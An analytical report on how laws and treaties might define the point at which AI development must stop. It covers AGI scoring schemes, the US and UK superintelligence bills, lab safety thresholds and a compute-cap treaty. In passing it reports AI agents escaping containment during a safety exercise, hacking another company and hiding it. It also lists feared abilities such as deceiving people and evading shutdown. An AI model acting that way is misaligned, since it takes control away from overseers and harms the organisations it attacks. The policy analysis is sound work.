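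From level 2 upwards, the table compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, which settles one of the arguments about human baselines. For CheXNet, the chest X-ray program, those adults are radiologists. A legislator could start a ban at a row in the "general" column, but the rows are far apart. A ban starting at level 2 would stop AI at the ability of an ordinary competent worker, while one starting at level 5 would allow AI that was better than 99 percent of specialists at most things.

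### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, replaces the levels with a score out of 100. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many psychologists use to classify human mental abilities, and gave each of these ten areas a weight of 10 percent:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
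- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, less than half of what GPT-5 scored two years later. Weighting each ability equally is easy to defend as neutral, but it can produce odd results. For example, a system that could not hear at all would lose as many points as one that could not reason about anything new.

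The cap on each area matters more for a stopping point because it hides how far a system exceeds people. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the AI systems that solved famous open problems in 2026 could not have scored any higher in that area. A system that was superhuman in nine areas but could not store memories would score 90 and fall short of AGI. The score is useful for finding gaps in a system's abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, but it can't show when AI has become generally superior to people.

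### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, gives the most demanding definition. It starts from a theoretical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both also worked on the 2026 paper, published in 2007. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. A task's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe it, and each extra bit of length halves the task's weight.

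A small example shows why this measure rewards breadth. Suppose there were only three tasks, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist with full marks on the three-bit task and nothing on the others would score 0.125, while an all-rounder with half marks on each would score about 0.44. With infinitely many tasks, a chess program's perfect play in one of them adds almost nothing to its score.

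Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many tasks and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. The weights would also be a strange choice for a government, since running a hospital takes a very long program to describe and would therefore count for practically nothing. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and that one could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest. They want it to show that intelligence is a continuum, so in their view they needn't define exactly where AGI and superintelligence begin. A research paper can reasonably leave those points undefined, but a law that can send people to prison needs an exact one.

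They use AGI to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, but that level is measured against skilled adults, which makes a great difference for specialist work. The median skilled adult who reads X-rays is a radiologist, while the median person can't read them at all. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. If that is right, AI will never be simply as capable as a person, because by the time it catches up at its weak tasks it will be far ahead at its strong ones.

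In the same paper, a superintelligence must outperform organizations as well as individuals. At a minimum, it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010, and it would be at least about ten times faster. For example, if 20,000 experts worked for ten years, they would put in 200,000 years of labour, and the superintelligence would have to do better within about one year.

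The date is there because human ability keeps rising as tools improve. If the experts could use any technology, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever beat them. Experts with 2010 technology could not do that in ten years. The date thus neatly avoids the difficulty that people who use an AI can always match it. Genewein and colleagues considered another solution, calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its performance. They rejected it partly because the threshold might be much higher, since people with AI tools may keep up for a long time.

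The 2010 standard is hard to apply to a real achievement, though. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and ten years is about 1,000 times as long. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, but nobody had assigned tens of thousands of them to it full time, so nobody knows whether such a group would have succeeded. The same is true of almost any task a regulator might pick. No regulator could therefore run the standard as a test, although it is a rough guide to how powerful a superintelligence would be.

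This bar would also allow a system that equalled human experts across a broad range of tasks without surpassing them, though Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They also count a collective of millions of copies as a single system. By their estimate, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so work costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If many copies of an expert-level system could coordinate well enough to outperform a whole research field, its owner might cross the bar by renting more computers, without training anything new.

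### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

American legislators have already tried to make general superiority over people a legal limit on AI. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The Senate version followed on 23 September and the House version a day later (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The House version defines this category as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

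The sponsors have described the ban in two ways. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the announcement, says the ban covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or which "can easily be modified" to have such capabilities. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A court would go by the text of the bill, which, according to The Standard, also describes AI that surpasses people in most fields.

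Much of this language is older. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill to test advanced AI. Its definition of superintelligence includes the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". The 2026 summary repeats the first nine of those words exactly, and also the phrase about easy modification. So the drafters very probably borrowed from the earlier bill, unless both bills had a common source.

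| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Summary, 3 September 2026 | Press release, 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people, the AI must | match or exceed | match or exceed | exceed |
| Across | most domains or tasks | a broad range of domains or tasks | most domains |
| Covers AI that people could easily modify to qualify | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| Must also be | autonomous for long periods, and potentially able to modify itself so as to escape control | nothing further | nothing further |
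| Alternative way to qualify | none | ability to disempower humanity | ability to destroy or disempower humanity |

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition required breadth, autonomy and self-modification together. A chatbot that equalled people at everything but only answered questions would not have met it, but would meet the definition in the 2026 summary. Imprecision also mattered less for Hawley and Blumenthal than it would for Sanders and Casar, who would use nearly the same words to decide what is a crime. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill obliges developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme, and it mentions superintelligence only as something the testers should watch for and prepare options against.

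### Which systems each wording might cover

Neither description specifies which humans the AI must match or exceed. If they are typical adults, the "broad range" wording almost certainly covers the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These models are better than a typical adult at mathematics, programming and many other things, and a broad range need not include most tasks. GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, could also qualify, in which case the ban would cover products that were on sale a year before the sponsors announced the ban. If the humans are skilled professionals, it is less clear whether current models qualify. They match professionals at many well-defined tasks, but none met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work.

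The "most domains" wording is narrower. If the baseline is a typical adult, lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers today's models, and the result would depend on how they divided mental work into domains. If the baseline is skilled professionals, it probably covers no existing system, and if it is the best person in each field, it certainly covers none. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* contrasts superintelligence with "today's AI chatbots". That contrast seems right for the "most domains" wording and doubtful for the other.

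"Match" may be the most important word. Nearly everyone else calls a system that matches people across most mental tasks AGI, so a superintelligence ban that covers AI that can "match or exceed" people also bans AGI. In the terms that Genewein and colleagues use, this lowers the stopping point from the ability of tens of thousands of experts to that of one median person. Prosecutors could then use companies' claims about AGI as evidence against them. Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, dated 10 September, notes that OpenAI's president had just declared that the AGI era had arrived.

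Reporters have shortened the definition further. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", with no mention of breadth. Without breadth, the definition could cover a calculator, which already exceeds people at arithmetic.

### What "easily" adds

Without the clause about modification, a developer could evade the ban by selling a model with one skill switched off, or with safeguards that buyers could remove in an afternoon. Under the clause, a regulator would probably treat Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 alike, because only their safeguards differ. The clause matters most for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), because anyone can retrain those models.

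But the clause doesn't limit who does the modifying, what it may cost, or what counts as a modification. Giving a model new tools might count. So might running 10,000 copies at once, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, although that leaves the model unchanged. What counts as "easily" also changes as computing gets cheaper. Suppose it takes $1 million of computing to retrain a model into a superintelligence, which few people would call easy. If that cost fell fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for running AI, it would be about $1,000 after five years. The model would have become illegal without being changed, and if its weights were public, nobody could recall it. A drafter could fix most of this by specifying a sum of money and a period of time.

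### The bill's other tests

An AI can also qualify as superintelligence without broad ability. Under the summary's definition, a system qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. This would include a system that was poor at most things but very good at, say, seizing control of computer networks. The press release of 23 September adds the ability to destroy humanity and drops "undermining". Dropping that word is probably an improvement, because people use it so loosely in politics. Both versions would be hard to test, because nobody can let a system try. Examiners would have to infer the answer from smaller abilities.

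The bill deals with some of those smaller abilities directly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, modifying their own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks to the list, and reports that the bill would forbid owning or funding such systems. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without human input.

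These precursor capabilities could matter before any comparison with people does. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. That looks like deception and an unauthorized cyberattack. If the bill's ban on precursors means what these accounts suggest, it may already cover some systems that are far from being better than people at nearly everything.

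The penalties make the vagueness more serious. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard reports that the prison terms apply to people who breach certain provisions recklessly. That gives developers who make honest mistakes some protection. But American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a defendant would surely ask which humans, which domains and how easily.

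The bill's supporters inside the industry include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, both quoted in the Los Angeles Times. Others share its aims but have not backed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that he was glad the sponsors were taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill was still in committee in November. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda on the first day. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January.

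### President Trump's new name for AI

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. He told the United Nations General Assembly that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. He said that "artificial" makes it "sound fake" and that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

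Common Dreams concluded that Trump didn't know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning in the field. If he was using it only as a new name for AI, then his promise to encourage superintelligence was a promise to encourage AI, which was already his policy, rather than to build machines that surpass people at everything. Listeners couldn't be sure which he meant. The new name would have little effect on the bill, which has its own definition of the term. But a federal document that used the new name could describe a spam filter as "super intelligence", and an official who read that the law forbids superintelligence would have to check which meaning applied.

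### Whether the bar comes too late

Some people who fear advanced AI object that a ban on general superiority would apply too late, because a system could cause a disaster with only the abilities that disaster requires. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from both AGI and superintelligence, since an AI might be able to design a dangerous virus or attack vital computer systems long before it could do most office jobs. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines supports the same objection. An AI that surpassed people at AI research and little else would be legal under the ban, and might improve itself far beyond the limit before anyone had finished testing it.

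The strength of this objection depends on how many abilities a disaster requires. Suppose there are 100 mental tasks, AI overtakes people at them in random order, and a ban applies once AI is better at 90. If a disaster requires AI to beat people at five particular tasks, there is a 55 percent chance that it will do so before the ban applies. If it requires twenty, the chance is only 7 percent. Breadth is therefore a reasonable warning sign for someone who thinks that taking power from humanity would require strength in many fields, but not for someone who thinks that one virus would be enough. The objection is stronger in practice because the order isn't random. Companies have put great effort into coding and AI research, which are among the abilities that worry people most.

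Supporters of a ban reply that they don't intend to wait for general superiority. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Time* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The Resistbot petition attributes a similar argument to Roman Yampolskiy, that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good answer to people who would delay legislation until the definition is perfect. It also counts against any law that applies only to systems proven to be superintelligent.

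A ban on development can apply earlier than a ban on possession, because a company that set out to build a superintelligence would break the law before it succeeded. But this works only if the company's aim is clear, and a developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was training a better coding assistant. The rest of Sanders and Casar's bill offers a stronger answer, since its pause and its ban on precursor capabilities would both apply well before AI was better than people at nearly everything. If those provisions worked, developers could hardly reach that point without first breaking one of them, so a case would seldom depend on comparing the AI with people.

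## The view that the stopping point is where people could lose control

Some legislators and campaigners would set the stopping point where people could lose control of an AI system, rather than where it exceeds human ability. A system could then outperform every living mathematician and still be legal, as long as it could not stop people from switching it off.

This approach addresses what most supporters of a halt fear. Few of them would worry about an AI that was better than people at 99 out of 100 mental tasks if anyone could turn it off. They would worry about one that was mediocre at nearly everything but could disable a country's police communications. A ban on general superiority would forbid the first and allow the second. It would also force lawmakers to choose a human baseline, whereas a ban based on loss of control depends on the more practical question of whether the authorities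 could still stop the system. The second test in Sanders and Casar's US bill, the ability to disempower humanity, also concerns loss of control, but their bill also includes a comparison with people, which a British bill omits.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In his speech, Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

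The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft the group published before Sobel introduced the bill. Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, later quoted the same definition of superintelligence, except with "capability" instead of "capabilities".

Under clause 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can do "serious damage" to British national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition contains nothing about intelligence, breadth or human performance.

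Clause 3 doesn't require the AI to act on its own, either. An earlier definition, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Clause 3 has no equivalent of "autonomously" or "escape human oversight", so a hacking tool that did exactly what a terrorist told it could count as a superintelligence. The drafters may have intended this, since the damage would be just as bad, but such a tool is very different from Sobel's rogue power, which no one commands.

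The definition still depends on human ability, because whether a system can neutralise the police depends on how good the police are. If the government improved its computer defences, a system could stop being a superintelligence without changing, and the same system might still be one in a country with weaker defences. This makes some sense, because the danger does depend on the defences. But a developer has to judge in advance whether its product could defeat the intelligence services, which keep their abilities secret. The draft also doesn't define "serious damage".

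### A calculator, a theorem prover and a hacking agent

Under clause 2, a system counts as AI only if it can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". A calculator's designers specified everything it does, so it is exempt and no one needs to consider what it could do to the police. The bill thus avoids a problem faced by any definition based on exceeding people, since calculators already exceed people at arithmetic.

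A program that proves theorems is a slightly harder case. An older one that searches for proofs by fixed rules might not be AI under clause 2. A modern one that has learned how to find proofs is AI, but it could prove every open conjecture about prime numbers without making the army any less effective. It would come close to meeting clause 3 only if its mathematics could be used against the authorities, for instance to break the codes that protect military messages.

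A hacking agent is clearly AI, and whether it is a superintelligence depends on what it can break into. An agent that could shut down military networks plainly qualifies, while one that steals passwords from small shops may evade the police but doesn't seriously damage national security. Real cases may fall between these two. In late November, a cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Benefit payments continued, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. If an AI system could do only that much, a prosecutor could argue that it made part of the government ineffective, and a defence lawyer could reply that the damage wasn't serious.

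The agent would be in trouble anyway, because the bill has separate rules for the abilities and resources that could lead to a superintelligence.

### How the bill treats precursors

The draft divides precursors into three kinds. The Home Secretary, the minister in charge, must list the items below in regulations and may add others.

| Precursor | What the minister must list | What the draft would do |
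|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | Make designated suppliers record their customers and report their capacity |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons | Forbid work designed to improve these skills, and require precautions against improving them by accident |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Forbid it |

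A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction, a condition missing from clause 3. Under clause 7, work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills counts as helping to develop a superintelligence. An individual who does this intentionally could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions are no defence, so a security firm could be guilty if it built a better hacking agent to find weaknesses in its clients' systems.

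In practice, this rule would probably matter far more than the definition of superintelligence. A developer would break it by making a hacking agent meaningfully better, long before the agent could threaten the army. A prosecutor would need to prove improvement and intent, which is much easier than proving that a machine could defeat the state.

The draft leaves unclear what the improvement is measured against. Clause 13 calls an improvement material if a competent expert would see a "meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". If the comparison is with the same system before training, any newly trained model would count as an enormous improvement, even a copy of a product already on sale. If the comparison is with the best system in existence, a company that was behind could catch up without its gains counting as material. An expert also might not call a 5 percent gain in break-ins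 meaningful, but ten such gains in a row compound to 63 percent. The draft allows regulations to set thresholds that count as evidence of a material improvement, so the minister could fix both problems by choosing a reference system and a date.

General models raise a further difficulty because training that makes a model better at programming tends to make it better at hacking. Clause 13 requires the minister to make developers manage abilities that carry over to a precursor skill, filter their training data, and avoid rewarding the forbidden skills. If a model still improves at these skills, clause 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing or helping to develop a superintelligence, though a court must still find that the developer behaved unreasonably. Depending on how strictly the minister uses these powers, most work on more capable general models could stop or nearly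 all of it could continue.

The scope of the ban on automated AI research depends on what counts as a stage of work. An AI acts with "material autonomy" if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. Suppose a British company used agents as OpenAI does, to complete research tasks lasting a few hours without help. The work would be legal if each task counts as one stage and a researcher approves the plan first, but it could be a crime if each experiment within the task counts as a stage.

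Under clause 29, the minister could order a developer to stop an activity if the minister reasonably believed that a precursor skill had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The developer would not need to have broken any rule. An order would last up to six months and could be renewed. This would let the government act before a disaster without deciding whether anything was a superintelligence, but one minister's judgment would then set the stopping point.

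The published draft also contains some errors. For example, its penalty for developers who ignore the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which requires the minister to review the reasoning behind those precautions.

### The government's response

The government declined to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but left room for narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government did not consider the bill the right approach. Sobel has written that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

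The government also rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access in Britain wouldn't prevent people from building or misusing systems elsewhere. The same objection applies to Sobel's bill, which covers only activities in the United Kingdom. The drafters address it in clause 32, which would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

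The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November but probably didn't take place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate six days later, led by an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, so the outcome is weak evidence of this one's merits.

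By 30 November, Burnham had adopted some of Sobel's language. He told a parliamentary committee that day that countries must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its first principle would be that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

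Burnham draws the line in a different place from Sobel. The bill would ban a system that could overpower the authorities, even if it had always obeyed them. Burnham's principle would allow that system for as long as people kept control of it. That is fine if they can be sure of keeping control, but the government's AI Security Institute had just written to him that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the institute is right, the only safe way to apply Burnham's principle to such systems may be not to build them yet, which is close to what Sobel wants.

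### Harm done and the capability to do harm

A year before Sobel's bill, Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI safety, criticized bans of this general kind in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). She objected to proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. If a rule defines what it forbids by the final catastrophe, she argued, it can't apply until the catastrophe has happened, and then nobody is left to enforce it. In her view, the law has to apply earlier, to the features that make the catastrophe possible.

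Her argument defeats any definition based on harm done. Manslaughter is defined that way, because nobody has committed it until someone is dead. But a law can also define a thing by its capability to do harm, and a gun is a firearm before anyone fires it. The phrase "could lead to human extinction" describes a capability, although a careless drafter might treat it as an outcome. Sobel's bill also defines superintelligence by capability, since it covers a system that "can cause" serious damage, so another article on Mondaq is misleading when it describes the bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes". Under the bill, a court could convict a developer before the system had done any damage, while every soldier and police officer was still at work.

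Hernández's objection still partly applies to the bill, but the problem is proof rather than timing. As with the US bill's test of disempowerment, a court would have to infer the capability from lesser abilities, and tests of those abilities are also limited. British firearms law had a milder version of this problem. For decades it applied to any "lethal barrelled weapon" without specifying how powerful a weapon had to be to count as lethal. Parliament settled the matter in 2017 by setting the threshold at a muzzle energy above one joule.

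### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Hernández wants AI law to have numbers of that sort, modeled on nuclear arms control. She points out that governments used thresholds rather than a ban on "whatever weapons might end humanity". The thresholds include 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Inspectors can check these, and ordinary weapons remain legal.

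The comparison is useful, but the numbers have a more limited purpose than she implies. The 8 kg and 25 kg figures are the International Atomic Energy Agency's rough estimates of the amounts from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors use them to determine how large a loss they must be able to detect. They aren't limits on possession, and several countries legally hold tonnes of plutonium under inspection. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, not a nuclear treaty. An AI equivalent might therefore be a level of ability at which inspectors must start watching closely, with a ban set somewhere above it.

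The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the critical mass for AGI, as a commenter on Hernández's post pointed out. Physics connects the mass of plutonium to the possibility of an explosion, but without similar knowledge about AGI, a precise number could still be wrong. Another commenter offered the former US ban on assault weapons as a warning. By this account, the ban partly regulated how military a rifle looked and left more powerful hunting rifles alone, so the features it defined so exactly had little to do with how many people a gun could kill. Hernández had viewed the ban more favorably in reply to an earlier comment, writing that whatever its flaws, its list of models, features and magazine sizes made it workable as law.

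### Whether the law can live with a fuzzy definition

Not everyone agrees that a ban needs bright lines. In a post that Hernández quotes, a writer who uses the name TsviBT asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem "when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". Courts regularly decide whether someone took reasonable care, or whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, though nobody can draw those lines exactly.

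Hernández answers that society can absorb a court's mistakes about murder, but not a mistake that ends civilization. She also expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines. She thinks companies would then treat the ban as they treat tax law, staying just within it while defeating perhaps 80 percent of its purpose, which would make it useless. So she wants a precise threshold and strict liability, under which a developer who crosses the threshold is liable regardless of intent.

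The first half of her answer is stronger than the second. A catastrophe would be an unusually harmful mistake, but that favours a cautious line more than a precise one. A vague rule with severe penalties can keep people further from danger than an exact rule with mild ones, because nobody knows how close is safe. Sobel's bill takes this approach. Its main offences require intention or recklessness, so they fall short of the strict liability Hernández wants, but they carry prison sentences. An executive can't budget for a life sentence the way a company can budget for a fine. If the fine is 10 percent of turnover and the chance of conviction is one in five, the expected cost is 2 percent of a year's turnover, which is small for a company that hopes to multiply its revenue.

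A commenter who works in Tokyo gave Japan's tax authority as an example of fuzzy rules that work. It keeps some of its lines vague, publishes answers to companies' questions, and doesn't feel bound by those answers when someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernández couldn't see this working in Europe without strict liability, and she worried that companies would move their most dangerous work abroad, though they could do that under precise rules too. A stronger objection is that a new AI regulator would lack the record of professionalism and published answers that, by the commenter's account, keeps the tax authority's method from becoming corrupt or unpredictable.

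### Attempts to name the dangerous abilities

Hernández suggested autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as measurable precursors that law could use, but only as illustrations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI should cross. Hernández observed that it proposed no concrete red lines. Its organizers offered examples, including AI that copies itself without permission and AI that nobody can switch off, but left the choice to governments. If the G20 agrees to Burnham's compact, it will do so after the 2026 deadline.

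Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be able to copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, yet neither ability is among the four skills that the published draft of his bill would require the minister to regulate. In the United States, the proposed federal agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office. Removal also goes further than the British draft's ban on improvement, because it would apply to abilities that systems already have. This difference matters in practice because several companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

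AI companies have written thresholds of their own, in voluntary safety frameworks that they revise often. In 2025, three leading developers each had one for AI research:

- OpenAI's applied to a model that helped as much as giving every one of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- Anthropic's applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely.
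- Google DeepMind's applied to a model that could fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

These thresholds are far apart, since a model might replace a junior researcher years before it could replace a whole team. All three also measure AI against people, so a regulator who borrowed them would again have to deal with human baselines. OpenAI at least ties its baseline to 2024, so it doesn't rise as researchers get better tools. Genewein and colleagues' use of 2010 technology has much the same effect. Google DeepMind had an autonomy threshold closer to Sobel's definition. It applied when a model understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that without further safeguards the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A company that crossed one of these thresholds generally had to add safeguards,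 but didn't have to stop for good.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed capability thresholds for loss of control. Sources do not even use the term in the same way, so the *Playbook* grades events by severity and duration, from minor deviations through bounded loss of control to a strict form. It mainly proposes limiting where people use AI systems, what tools the systems can reach and what permissions they have. A regulator could keep AI away from the controls of a power station today without knowing which ability would make it dangerous there. But limits on use would not prevent a company from building a system capable of breaking them.

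## The view that the stopping point should be a cap on computing power and research

A ban on general superiority or on loss of control depends on what an AI system can do, which nobody can reliably predict before developers train it. Some supporters of a halt would therefore limit what goes into AI. The main inputs are computing power, data, and algorithms (the methods that turn the other two into a working model). Governments can count chips and arithmetic operations in advance, without deciding which human abilities matter, and they can set the limit well below the point where they expect danger.

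The policy researcher Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Scher thinks the driver should brake because the edge is getting closer, even though the driver can't see it. The analogy is a good answer to someone who accepts that the danger exists but wants to know how close it is before stopping. It isn't evidence that the danger exists, and it leaves out the possible benefits of continuing, such as new medicines.

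A limit on training also has to come early because a trained model is hard to get rid of. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the top openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy of a model has been deleted.

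### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky founded. Their draft treaty is a conditional prohibition that might last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and could each veto its main decisions.

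The draft measures training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It has these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would have to show the coalition's technical staff all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical staff could stop a run if the model began to show worrying abilities. They could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

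Enforcement depends on finding the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore reach the lowest threshold without telling anyone, but a much larger secret training run on one such cluster would be slow. Using many clusters might be faster, so the draft also bans research on ways to spread training across them.

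Small clusters would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The threshold of 16 is thus a compromise between what would be dangerous and what inspectors could find. An earlier draft set it at eight.

### What the treaty means by superintelligence

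Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI so superhuman in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This resembles the tests of disempowerment and serious damage in the American and British bills, and it would be just as hard to apply to a real system. But enforcing the treaty would hardly depend on the definition, because under the same article, anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. An inspector would only have to show that a run used too many operations, even if it produced a harmless weather model.

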